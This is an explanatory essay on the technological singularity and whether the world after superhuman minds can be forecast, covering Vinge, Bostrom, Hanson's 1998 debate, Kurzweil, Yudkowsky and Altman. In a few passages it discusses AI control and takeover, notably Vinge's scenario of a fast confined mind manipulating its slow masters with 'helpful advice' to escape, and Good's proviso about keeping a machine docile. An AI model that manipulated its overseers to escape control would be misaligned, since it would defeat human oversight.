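# The technological singularity and the claim that the future after it cannot be forecast

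## What it means to say the future cannot be forecast

The technological singularity is a supposed point in the future at which minds greater than human begin to drive technical progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term its present sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He also claimed that people living before that point cannot know what the world will be like after it (the unpredictability claim). Others have since concluded from this that nobody can foresee what will become of money, property or the law. Judging the claim requires knowing what it rules out, since "cannot be forecast" can mean anything from "nobody can name the year" to "nobody can know anything at all".

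A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The definition concerns only ability, and Vinge allowed for several ways of reaching it. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design successively better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) reproduces the passage. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beats every human at intellectual tasks will build a better machine than humans could. That machine will build a better one again, and human intelligence will end up "far behind".

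Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays at a fixed level X while machine intelligence rises linearly as a + bt, where t is time. Machines overtake humans at t = (X − a)/b without any acceleration. This might still shock people, because they notice differences between minds near their own level much more readily than differences between minds far below it.

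### Three claims under one word

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and regretted that there were so many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already narrowed the term to three meanings in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate run by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and people on an email list then argued about his idea for two weeks.

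Bostrom used the name Verticality for the claim that technical progress will become so fast that its graph is almost vertical. Superintelligence is his name for the claim that minds beyond the human level will exist, and Unpredictability for the claim that we cannot predict from present knowledge what happens after a certain date. Sandberg lists this last sense as the "prediction horizon". Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims but could not tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people had forecast the result rather well, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but still wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge replied that he saw Verticality as just a plausible side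 effect of creating superintelligence.

The three claims do not have to be true together. Sandberg's straight-line model has superintelligence without verticality. He also reviews growth models in which larger populations produce more inventions, which in turn support larger populations, until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, without any mind above the human level. Unpredictability can occur without either superintelligence or verticality. The version of Sandberg's survey reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) includes Hamacher's model of a market with ordinary buyers and sellers. The quantity on sale sets the next price, producers respond to that price with a new quantity, and the cycle repeats. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, meaning that a small error about the starting state grows exponentially. If the error doubles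 every round, a forecaster who begins with an error of 1% has one larger than 100% after seven rounds. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about three rounds.

Later definitions still differ on whether a singularity must be unpredictable. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a definition with three elements, none of which concerns forecasting: some quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes "inherent unpredictability" the fourth element of its definition. Including unpredictability seems a mistake, because it makes the claim that a singularity cannot be forecast true by definition. If people did manage to foresee what a superintelligence would do, its arrival would no longer count as a singularity. It is better to keep "singularity" for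 the event and treat its unpredictability as a claim that may or may not be true.

### The strong form and the mild form

The strong form of the unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after the singularity. Vinge's early phrase was "completely unknowable". Bostrom pointed out that this goes beyond saying that people now know little about that world, which is easy to grant. It means they could not learn more, however hard they tried. He also argued that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the later world, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since any effort is as likely to hurt as to help.

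Vinge himself offered the mild form of the claim in 1998, under pressure from his critics. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

These claims are very different, though they are easy to confuse. The mild form is only comparative, so it could be true even if people forecast a great deal about life after the singularity, as long as they followed the course of progress less well than their grandparents had followed the coming of electricity. Someone who accepts it can still plan and insure, with wider margins for error, whereas the strong form leaves no basis for planning. Establishing the mild form therefore does not by itself support the strong one. Vinge did not entirely choose between them. He called the mild form "still very credible" and said that his intuition continued to favour the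 strong version. Yet he also wrote that, if the passage to superintelligence is slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death, which is hard to reconcile with the view that we can learn nothing from such speculation.

Another difference between the two, which may matter more, is that the mild form is about understanding and the strong form is about knowing what will happen. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and remarked that understanding a thing does not imply being able to predict it. Geologists, for example, understand earthquakes quite well but cannot say when the next one will happen. Bostrom described the reverse case, prediction without understanding. Suppose people somehow knew the later world would contain as much pleasure as physically possible. They might still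 be unable to work out what arrangement of matter achieves this, and they would have no idea what it is like to live there. In that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we might still predict many aspects of their behaviour. The mild form could therefore be entirely correct even if a good deal of forecasting remained possible.

### Five things a forecast can be

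People who doubt that anyone can forecast the future usually have in mind point forecasts, which give a single date or number. The literature on the singularity contains many of these. For example, the survey reprinted by More and Vita-More includes Gerald Hawkins's equation for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thought, which is based on five data points and converges on the year 2053. Such forecasts often fail, but their failure is weak evidence that the future cannot be forecast, because a sufficiently exact guess about almost anything will be wrong.

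Nielsen based his account of predictability on probabilities, which are a more modest kind of forecast. His example was the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be certain of the result beforehand, but the information available justified a very high probability of a Clinton win, and to that extent the election was predictable. On this account, a future is predictable when forecasters have grounds for giving its various possibilities unequal probabilities. The strong form of the claim would therefore hold only if every possible world after the singularity looked equally likely. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to suppose that people could make no useful predictions at all. His test seems right, because it requires much less than certainty and is how people judge forecasts in every other field.

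A conditional forecast has the form "if A, then B". For example, Bostrom forecast that if several independent superintelligences compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. He suspected that there might not be several, but a conditional forecast can be good even if its author doubts the condition or has no view on it.

A bound on what is possible is a forecast of what will not happen. Nielsen, whose own field is quantum computing, gave the example of copying quantum states. In 1982 two groups of researchers used elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If quantum mechanics is right, this limit holds for any future machine, however clever its designer. Nielsen acknowledged that such limits are arguably not the interesting ones. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about how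 social, political and economic institutions will develop, given how badly such forecasts go even within existing society.

Finally, scenarios describe one way things could go without assigning it a probability. Vinge liked these best. In one of his, two states race to build a superintelligence, each spying on the other with better and better technology, until both take very large risks in the last few hours. He admitted that his scenarios were inconsistent with one another and thought this natural. He valued them partly because people can use them to learn what symptoms to watch for. His own signs of an approaching singularity included lasting unemployment caused by technology, and engineers turning to non-deterministic, biological methods for their largest software systems. Once a scenario includes such signs, it is a conditional forecast, and events can count against it.

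The strong form of the claim must rule out every useful probability, conditional forecast and bound, as well as every point forecast. Most of the evidence offered for it, the long record of bad predictions about technology, concerns only point forecasts. *The Future of Humanity* grants that this record is notoriously poor but rejects the conclusion that planners should do without prediction. As an example of that conclusion, it cites a paper on nanotechnology in which Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argue that predictability is irrelevant because preparing for the future requires a base of knowledge and a capacity to learn, not accurate prediction. Their argument is reasonable for point forecasts, but a town that spends its money on a flood wall instead of snow ploughs has put a higher probability on floods, even if nobody there calls it a forecast.

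### What "no better than a guess" means

Probabilities have the further advantage that one can mark them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what then happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. The score ranges from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer every time.

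Someone who knows nothing and answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question has an average score of 0.25, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. Someone who says "90%" each time and is right nine times in ten does better. Nine of their forecasts have a gap of 0.1, which squares to 0.01, and one has a gap of 0.9, which squares to 0.81, so the average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10, or 0.09. If the same person also says "90%" on matters where they are right only half the time, their score there is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering "50%".

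The prediction horizon is the date beyond which a forecaster does no better than an uninformed guess. For evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, that means a Brier score no better than 0.25. The horizon depends on the forecaster and the kind of question. Astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead, but no one can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next spring.

The score also shows how far apart the two forms of the claim are. If the strong form is true, no forecaster can expect to do better than 0.25 on any such question about the world after the singularity. The mild form is about understanding, but applied to prediction it would hold if scores worsened from 0.09 to, say, 0.20. A forecaster who says "72%" and is right 72% of the time scores about 0.20, and is still well worth listening to.

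The baseline needs care. If nine in ten of the events on a list happen, anyone can score 0.09 by writing "90%" beside each one without reading the questions, so that score is impressive only when the outcomes are more evenly split. The harder problem is that an uninformed guess depends on how the possibilities are divided. Asked whether humans will own most of the world's wealth a century after the singularity, a person with no information says 50%. If "no" is divided into "machines will own it" and "ownership will have ceased to exist", the same person, treating the three answers as equally likely, puts the chance of human ownership at one in three, despite having learned nothing new. So even someone who claims total ignorance of the later world has to start from some list of what it might contain.

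## Where the term "singularity" came from

The earliest use of "singularity" for technical progress that Vinge knew of is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress gave the impression that history was approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

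Vinge credited the phrase to von Neumann. But the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, without quotation marks, so readers cannot tell which of the two men chose the word. Ulam also wrote his first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline, as he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter (Ulam, 1957).

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. The function $e^{1/z}$ has one at z = 0. As z approaches zero through the positive numbers, the function grows to infinity. Through the negative numbers it falls to zero, and along the imaginary axis it circles for ever without settling. The function 1/z, by contrast, becomes infinite as z approaches zero from any direction, so its singularity is not essential.

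Ulam may not have intended this technical sense in the obituary, but it is consistent with his description of how von Neumann made forecasts. Von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail and projected it forward by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first known, and it cannot supply a value at an essential singularity. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come.

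Whatever Ulam meant by the word, his sentence is about how much human life will change and does not claim that nobody can know what comes next. Vinge later read that claim into it. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he described von Neumann as thinking that technology would advance until the situation became unknowable. Vinge thought they differed on the cause. He had written in 1993 that von Neumann was apparently "still thinking of normal progress", whereas he himself had in mind the creation of superhuman minds.

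The statistician I. J. Good supplied that cause but did not use the word "singularity". He gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and published them as a long paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought that designers of such a machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. His table of contents therefore lists mostly theories of meaning, information retrieval and groups of brain cells. He discusses the intelligence explosion in only a few sentences.

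Good made several forecasts in those sentences. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He also wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg leaves out that proviso when he quotes the passage, but it makes Good's statement a conditional forecast about the world after such a machine. Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway correctly but failed to pursue "its most disturbing consequences".

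### A problem for novelists

Vinge told Locus that he first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a scientific panel. It had occurred to him there that once the creative impetus no longer came from humans, the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the magazine Omni. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it under January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Some later pages give the wrong year. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, for example, gives January 1993. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, settled the date by publishing a scan of the Omni page. The wrong date puts the column two months before Vinge's best-known paper, when in fact heworked on the idea for ten years in between, mainly as a fiction writer.

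The column is largely about the trouble the idea causes for fiction. Vinge wrote that creating greater intelligences would carry the world "far beyond our understanding", and that this prospect already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to a future among the stars. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes him as saying that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, presumably because the war would set technology back.

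His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the difficulty in another way. The characters spend the crucial period in stasis fields, devices in which no time passes, and come out to find the Earth empty. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, recounts how they piece together what happened. Innovations that used to take years were taking months, then days, and then the record stops. The characters call this moment the Singularity, meaning the point where "extrapolation breaks down" and people need new models, which are "beyond our intelligence". The novel shows the world before and after the event but not the event itself. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists similar techniques used by other authors, who stop the story before the takeoff or show it through animals and people whom the change has passed by.

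Vinge brought the idea to engineers in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) still relied mainly on novelists for evidence. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead. Galactic empires had seemed to belong to a post-human world, and now even interplanetary empires did. Vinge expected other creative fields to face the same problem, and reported that thoughtful comic-book writers worried about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could do everything on the page.

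The experience of these writers is weak evidence that nobody can forecast the later world, because a novel requires far more than a forecast does. A novelist has to show what the characters want and what they do all day, in enough detail for a reader to believe it. A forecaster can put the chance that people will still own land at 70% without being able to write a conversation between two landowners. Even Vinge, in his own paper, wrote without qualification that the world after the singularity would involve "extremely high-bandwidth networking", and he thought people could make their "best guesses" about it by considering minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

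Vinge's most extreme wording came two years later, in an interview with Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*. The magazine printed it in 1995 as *Singular Visionary*. In the Elon/Pew Predictions Database's transcription, Vinge explained the name by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Neither the passage from the *Omni* column nor the NASA paper goes quite so far. Much of the 1998 debate was about this sentence. Nielsen placed it at the head of his comments, and Hanson begged Vinge to disavow it.

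Vinge retreated to the mild form in 1998 but later returned to the strong one. At the age of 63 he told Reason magazine that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". A flatworm cannot form even a vague idea of opera, so the comparison belongs with the strong form. His earlier strong statement to a journalist may therefore not have been a simple overstatement. He seems to have moved between the two forms for decades, so a reader who quotes him in support of the unpredictability claim needs to give the date of the quotation.

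### What Vinge took from physics

In the Omni column, Vinge compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. People who borrow the metaphor often confuse two features of a black hole. The event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, not even light, so nobody outside can see in. The singularity lies at the centre, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that there "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

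Many readers have taken the metaphor to mean that technology or intelligence will become infinite. Sandberg noted that some therefore dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. He found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible, although some growth formulas do reach infinity at a finite date. Vinge said in 1998 that he had never meant the term to imply infinity. He wanted to borrow from relativity, and from the mathematics behind it, the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness, and he liked another commentator's proposed alternative, "the transcendence".

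A simpler case from physics shows what this sort of failure involves. Newton's formula for the Earth's pull on a stone is

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant, M and m are the masses of the Earth and the stone, and r is the stone's distance from the Earth's centre. As r approaches zero, the formula gives a force that grows without limit. But a stone that someone lowered down a shaft to the centre would feel no such thing. The formula treats the Earth's mass as if it all sat at one point, and below the surface that stops being a good approximation. In a planet of even density the pull shrinks in proportion to r, and at the centre it is zero.

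The infinity in the formula was a sign that the model no longer applied, and a better model gives a definite answer. Many physicists hope that a quantum theory of gravity will similarly describe what general relativity cannot about black holes. The comparison with physics therefore supports only the conclusion that current methods of extrapolation will stop working at some point. To reach the strong form, Vinge also needs the premise, which his characters state in *Marooned in Realtime*, that the replacement models are too hard for human minds. That premise may be true, but it rests on his view of what superhuman minds would be like, and the comparison with physics doesn't support it.

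### How the meaning split

Other people soon used the word for things Vinge had not meant. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character credits Vinge with the idea but describes the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Vinge thought that rapid change without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

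Brand reported that by 1999 some enthusiasts had agreed the singularity would come in 2035, give or take a few years. Vinge himself had named a range of years in 1993. Brand also reported that people who used the term all held that the future becomes drastically unpredictable beyond the singularity. These beliefs are compatible, because someone can predict when an event will happen without knowing what will follow it.

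The inventor Ray Kurzweil went much further towards forecasting. He popularised the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and LessWrong's entry on the singularity gives his predicted date as 2045. Kurzweil gets such dates by projecting trends in areas like internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. He bases the projections on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary of the law, each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself rises. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out, but another then takes over and growth continues.

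If the law holds, a forecaster can predict that some method will replace today's chips without knowing which one. The law describes totals and trends, so it could be true even if nobody could describe a single invention of 2045 in advance. Kurzweil's singularity is a stretch of a curve that he thinks people can draw beforehand. This is close to the opposite of what Vinge meant by the word, which was the point where such curves stop being useful. Sandberg's list of meanings accordingly puts Kurzweil under "accelerating change" and Vinge under "prediction horizon".

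Years earlier, Sandberg's list had only three senses, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in Hanson's 1998 debate. In the first, the Transcension, people change into something completely different and unknowable. The second is the Inflexion Point, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. The third is the Wall, or prediction horizon, a date after which things become too strange to predict or understand. Broderick thought the Wall resembled the Transcension only because of our ignorance. If he was right, the Wall's date may move further into the future as forecasters learn more. An inflexion point might even make forecasting easier, because change slows after it. Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey.

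The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered the classification that people now cite most often for the three main meanings. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion into schools, and gave each a core claim and a stronger one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
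| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far weirder than most science fiction | Only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the later future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and minds surge up to superintelligence |

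Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI. That contradicts both the strong Event Horizon claim, that such predictions are impossible, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, that progress would speed up once it ran at the pace of transistors instead of neurons. On the second claim, a curve fitted to the human era would be too slow. He found it "very annoying" when writers mashed the schools together into what he called "Singularity paste".

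None of the three core claims implies that the later world is unpredictable, since a very weird world may still allow forecasts. Only one school claims unpredictability, and only in its strong version. The strong version of the Intelligence Explosion is itself a forecast about what superhuman minds will do, so anyone who believes it must reject the strong form of the unpredictability claim.

Yudkowsky identified the Event Horizon as the original meaning of the term and credited Vinge with coining it. This is roughly right, apart from Ulam's earlier use of the word. But in 1993 Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and in 1995 he gave unknowability as the reason for its name. He expected superhuman minds to arrive and thought they would make the future unknowable.

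### "Past the event horizon"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the vocabulary of this debate in his essay of June 10, 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, and declared that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated argument on social media about whether he was right. Altman himself wrote, more cautiously, that existing tools were helping researchers build better AI. He said this was not the same as a system updating its own code autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

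Altman used the event horizon to mean a point of no return, but not a limit on what people can foresee. He forecast that systems able to produce new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. He also predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", whereas Vinge had described the singularity as an opaque wall.

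Vinge wanted the word "singularity" to convey, in part, a place where the model fails, but the smooth exponential that Altman describes has no such place. Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but that it is "one smooth curve". If a quantity doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times as large in ten years, and ten years ago it was about a thousandth of its present size. These ratios are the same from every date on the curve, so there is no special date at which the model would fail.

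Altman kept a little of the unpredictability claim. He wrote that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, and that nobody knows how far beyond the human level intelligence can go. But he still forecast prices, jobs and family life, so his view fits the mild form of the claim at most. His confidence is not much evidence that the later world is foreseeable, since he runs a company with an obvious interest in making it sound manageable.

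Altman's critics also made forecasts rather than arguing that the future was unpredictable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when the default was clearly that it would not be.

An older claim that the singularity has already come keeps the unpredictability that Altman dropped. The SF Encyclopedia mentions people who argue that some version of the singularity has already happened, because earlier generations could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones. This version does not require superhuman minds. If they are right, people have already lived through a singularity, and they still had bank accounts and paid rent afterward.

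## The argument that lesser minds cannot predict greater ones

Vinge's main reason for calling the later world unknowable was that minds greater than ours would be in charge of it. He never laid the argument out in steps, but his 1993 paper and his 1998 replies to critics suggest this version:

1. Minds greater than human will exist.
2. Those minds will shape events.
3. A mind cannot model another mind that is far above it.
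4. So humans cannot forecast the events that those minds shape.

In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030, though he also took seriously the possibility that they would never arrive. In the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the outcomes by likelihood but called it foolish to bet on them. He considered the most likely outcome to be a very hard takeoff, in which superintelligence develops within hours to months from a network of many small cooperating processes. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because engineers never learn to manage very complex software.

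Vinge showed how that failure might happen by imagining a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so a computer a million times as powerful would be only six steps ahead. He did not claim that the law was true, but if something like it is, the argument fails at its first step.

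The claim that superhuman minds will shape events is also open to doubt. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the philosopher Max More quotes Vinge as saying that humans would no longer be "at center stage" and that the world "will be driven by those other intelligences". Nielsen questioned this in 1998, pointing out that very intelligent people often have no wish to rule. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and superhuman machines might also want things that people do not compete for. If so, much of human life would stay as predictable as it is now.

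Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he worried about "second and third rate superhumans" who would be stuck on Earth with us. If Nielsen is right, the argument applies only to the parts of the world that superhuman minds control, which could be nearly everything or rather little.

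Most of the 1998 debate was about the remaining premise. People used to tell Vinge that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one, but he noticed that Hanson's commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind thinks better in some way that speed alone cannot provide. He found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but wrote that the difference "appears to be profound".

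Vinge's example of weak superhumanity is a prisoner confined to his house by masters who think a million times more slowly than he does. During one of their days, he has about 2,700 years to plan his escape. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free. He also thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years for the prisoner.

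Vinge illustrated the limits of speed by imagining a dog's mind running very fast. He asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still be unable to do long division. Vinge allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

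The argument depends on strong superhumanity. A sped-up human would still want company and resent insults, so people already know a great deal about how such a mind works. Vinge accepted something close to this about uploads, which are copies of human brains running on computers. If they only ran faster, he wrote, they "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would not take them beyond the original blueprint. They would seem superhuman only to the outside world. Outsiders might not keep up with everything the uploads did, but they could follow any single piece of the work if they had the time.

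Vinge's reason for expecting rapid progress supports only weak superhumanity. In the version Hanson quoted during the debate, natural selection tries things out in the real world, at the world's own pace. Humans try things out in their heads, several orders of magnitude faster, and they are now building machines that will run the trials faster still. Since this last step only increases speed, it gives no reason to expect thoughts that humans could not follow.

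The example of a dog's mind running at high speed shows that speed cannot make up for every difference between minds, but it is weaker evidence that another such difference exists above the human level. People can see what the dog lacks because they have it themselves. Nobody can name what humans lack, but one would expect that whether or not such a thing exists.

### Two readings of "cannot model"

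The premise that a mind cannot model one far above it may mean only that the lesser mind cannot model the greater one completely, which is almost certainly true. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states, so it cannot hold a separate description for every state of a larger memory. But prediction does not require a complete model. People predict their neighbours all the time without one, and an engineer can calculate the pressure in a sealed bottle of air from the temperature, the volume and the amount of air, without tracking the more than 10²² molecules inside.

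The premise may instead mean that the lesser mind cannot model the greater one even crudely. Vinge's conclusion would then follow, but he had no proof of this premise and relied largely on analogies with animals.

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that this assumes a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can understand those far above it. In his view, understanding depends on whether a mind can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can express a vast range of claims in language, and they have sciences, such as computer science and the study of animal behaviour, that deal with minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does.

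Hanson allowed that the best account of the new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop such concepts, or that someone could not explain them to us.

Hanson's objection seriously weakens the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible, but it does less to weaken the claim that they are unpredictable. Following an explanation is much easier than making a forecast. A schoolchild can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers in about ten minutes, but very few would have come up with it. If a superhuman mind explained each of its actions afterwards, people might understand all of them without having foreseen any.

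*Re: The Singularity*, an email to the same list in July 1998, also predicts that whatever happens will very likely be explainable to us, because humans can act as universal Turing machines. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given a description of it and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same. If a superhuman mind is a program, a person could in principle work through it line by line.

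Working through the program's operations would take a person too long. Suppose the program performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as many as the largest supercomputers, and the person performs one. The person would need more than 30 billion years, over twice the age of the universe, to work through one second of the program's computation. Even after following every step, the person might not understand the purpose of any of them.

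Damien Sullivan, another of Hanson's commentators, thought such gaps were only a matter of size. He compared them to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, roughly 4,000 times as much. A difference in kind would be more like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he considered it a matter of faith that anything differs from humans in that way. He may well be right in principle, but a difference in size can still matter in practice, because a 4-kilobyte machine may be too slow to run a 16-megabyte program in a useful amount of time.

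### The butterfly and the firm

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) thought that comparisons with insects needed more care. Insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand people is no surprise, but they do act on a rough model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Finney concluded that this model works about as well for humans as for everything else. Butterflies avoid large animals, and this helps them with people, some of whom try to catch them with nets. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have even thrived around humans. People might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

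This is a good answer to the claim that a lesser mind cannot model a greater one at all. It also shifts the question from whether we can understand such a mind to whether our predictions are useful, which is what someone planning for the future needs to know.

It is less clear how far the butterfly's success carries over to humans. Avoiding large animals helps a butterfly escape nets, but it doesn't help when a farmer ploughs up the meadow. The habit also evolved over a very long time, as butterflies that ignored large animals tended to get eaten. Animals that cope well with people have generally had many generations to adjust, while people who forecast the world after the singularity have no experience of it. This seems a better point for Vinge than the goldfish. However, humans, unlike butterflies, can reason about creatures they have never met. Hanson's sciences of mind matter mainly because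 people without experience have to rely on theory.

Sullivan thought that people had some experience of superhuman minds, because firms and markets are such minds. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. The head of a large company is an ordinary person whose decisions rest on more prior work than any one person could do. During the Second World War, much of the economy converted to war production, and most of it returned to civilian production afterwards. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity "happened already".

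He did not ask how well people can forecast firms, but the answer bears on Vinge's argument. A passenger who could not design any part of a 747 can predict that it will probably land at the airport on the ticket. An airline knows that Boeing will charge for a new one. Boeing's share price next month is much harder to predict. No one person fully understands a firm or a market, yet people forecast some things about them well and others badly.

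The example of the firm is limited because firms are made of people. Somebody at Boeing understands each part of the aeroplane, the staff have familiar motives, and everything happens at a human pace. Still, Vinge's own picture of a strongly superhuman mind had something in common with a firm. In 1993 he expected it to be a society of many parts, some of them roughly equal to a human being. One of the scenarios he thought plausible in 1998 was Metaman, in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single superorganism. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said this version happened centuries ago.

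### Vinge's replies

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with human-level cognition can understand higher ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He had an intuition that Hanson was wrong, and some reasons for it. One was that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from ours, which Hanson granted. Several others depended on analogies with distributed systems, in which many processes run at once on separate machines. Vinge apologised for assuming so much in these analogies about what superhuman minds would be like.

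Near the end of the email debate, he said more about distributed systems, whose processes are always changing. If some of those processes were at least as capable as a human being, he expected "weird things" to happen to the idea of a self that persists over time.

When people predict one another, they assume that someone who signs a lease in May will be the same person in June, with much the same wants. That assumption would be useless for a mind that had split into several minds or merged with others, however intelligent it was. But the difficulty would then come from the mind's strangeness and have little to do with its superiority. Ant colonies are also strange, and people have learned to predict some things about them by studying them.

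Vinge also thought the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, jokingly adding "or a goldfish" in brackets. The choice of animal affects how much humans could predict. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper brings the food and which one is easily annoyed. If superhuman minds differ from humans as much as humans differ from chimpanzees, humans should be able to predict quite a lot.

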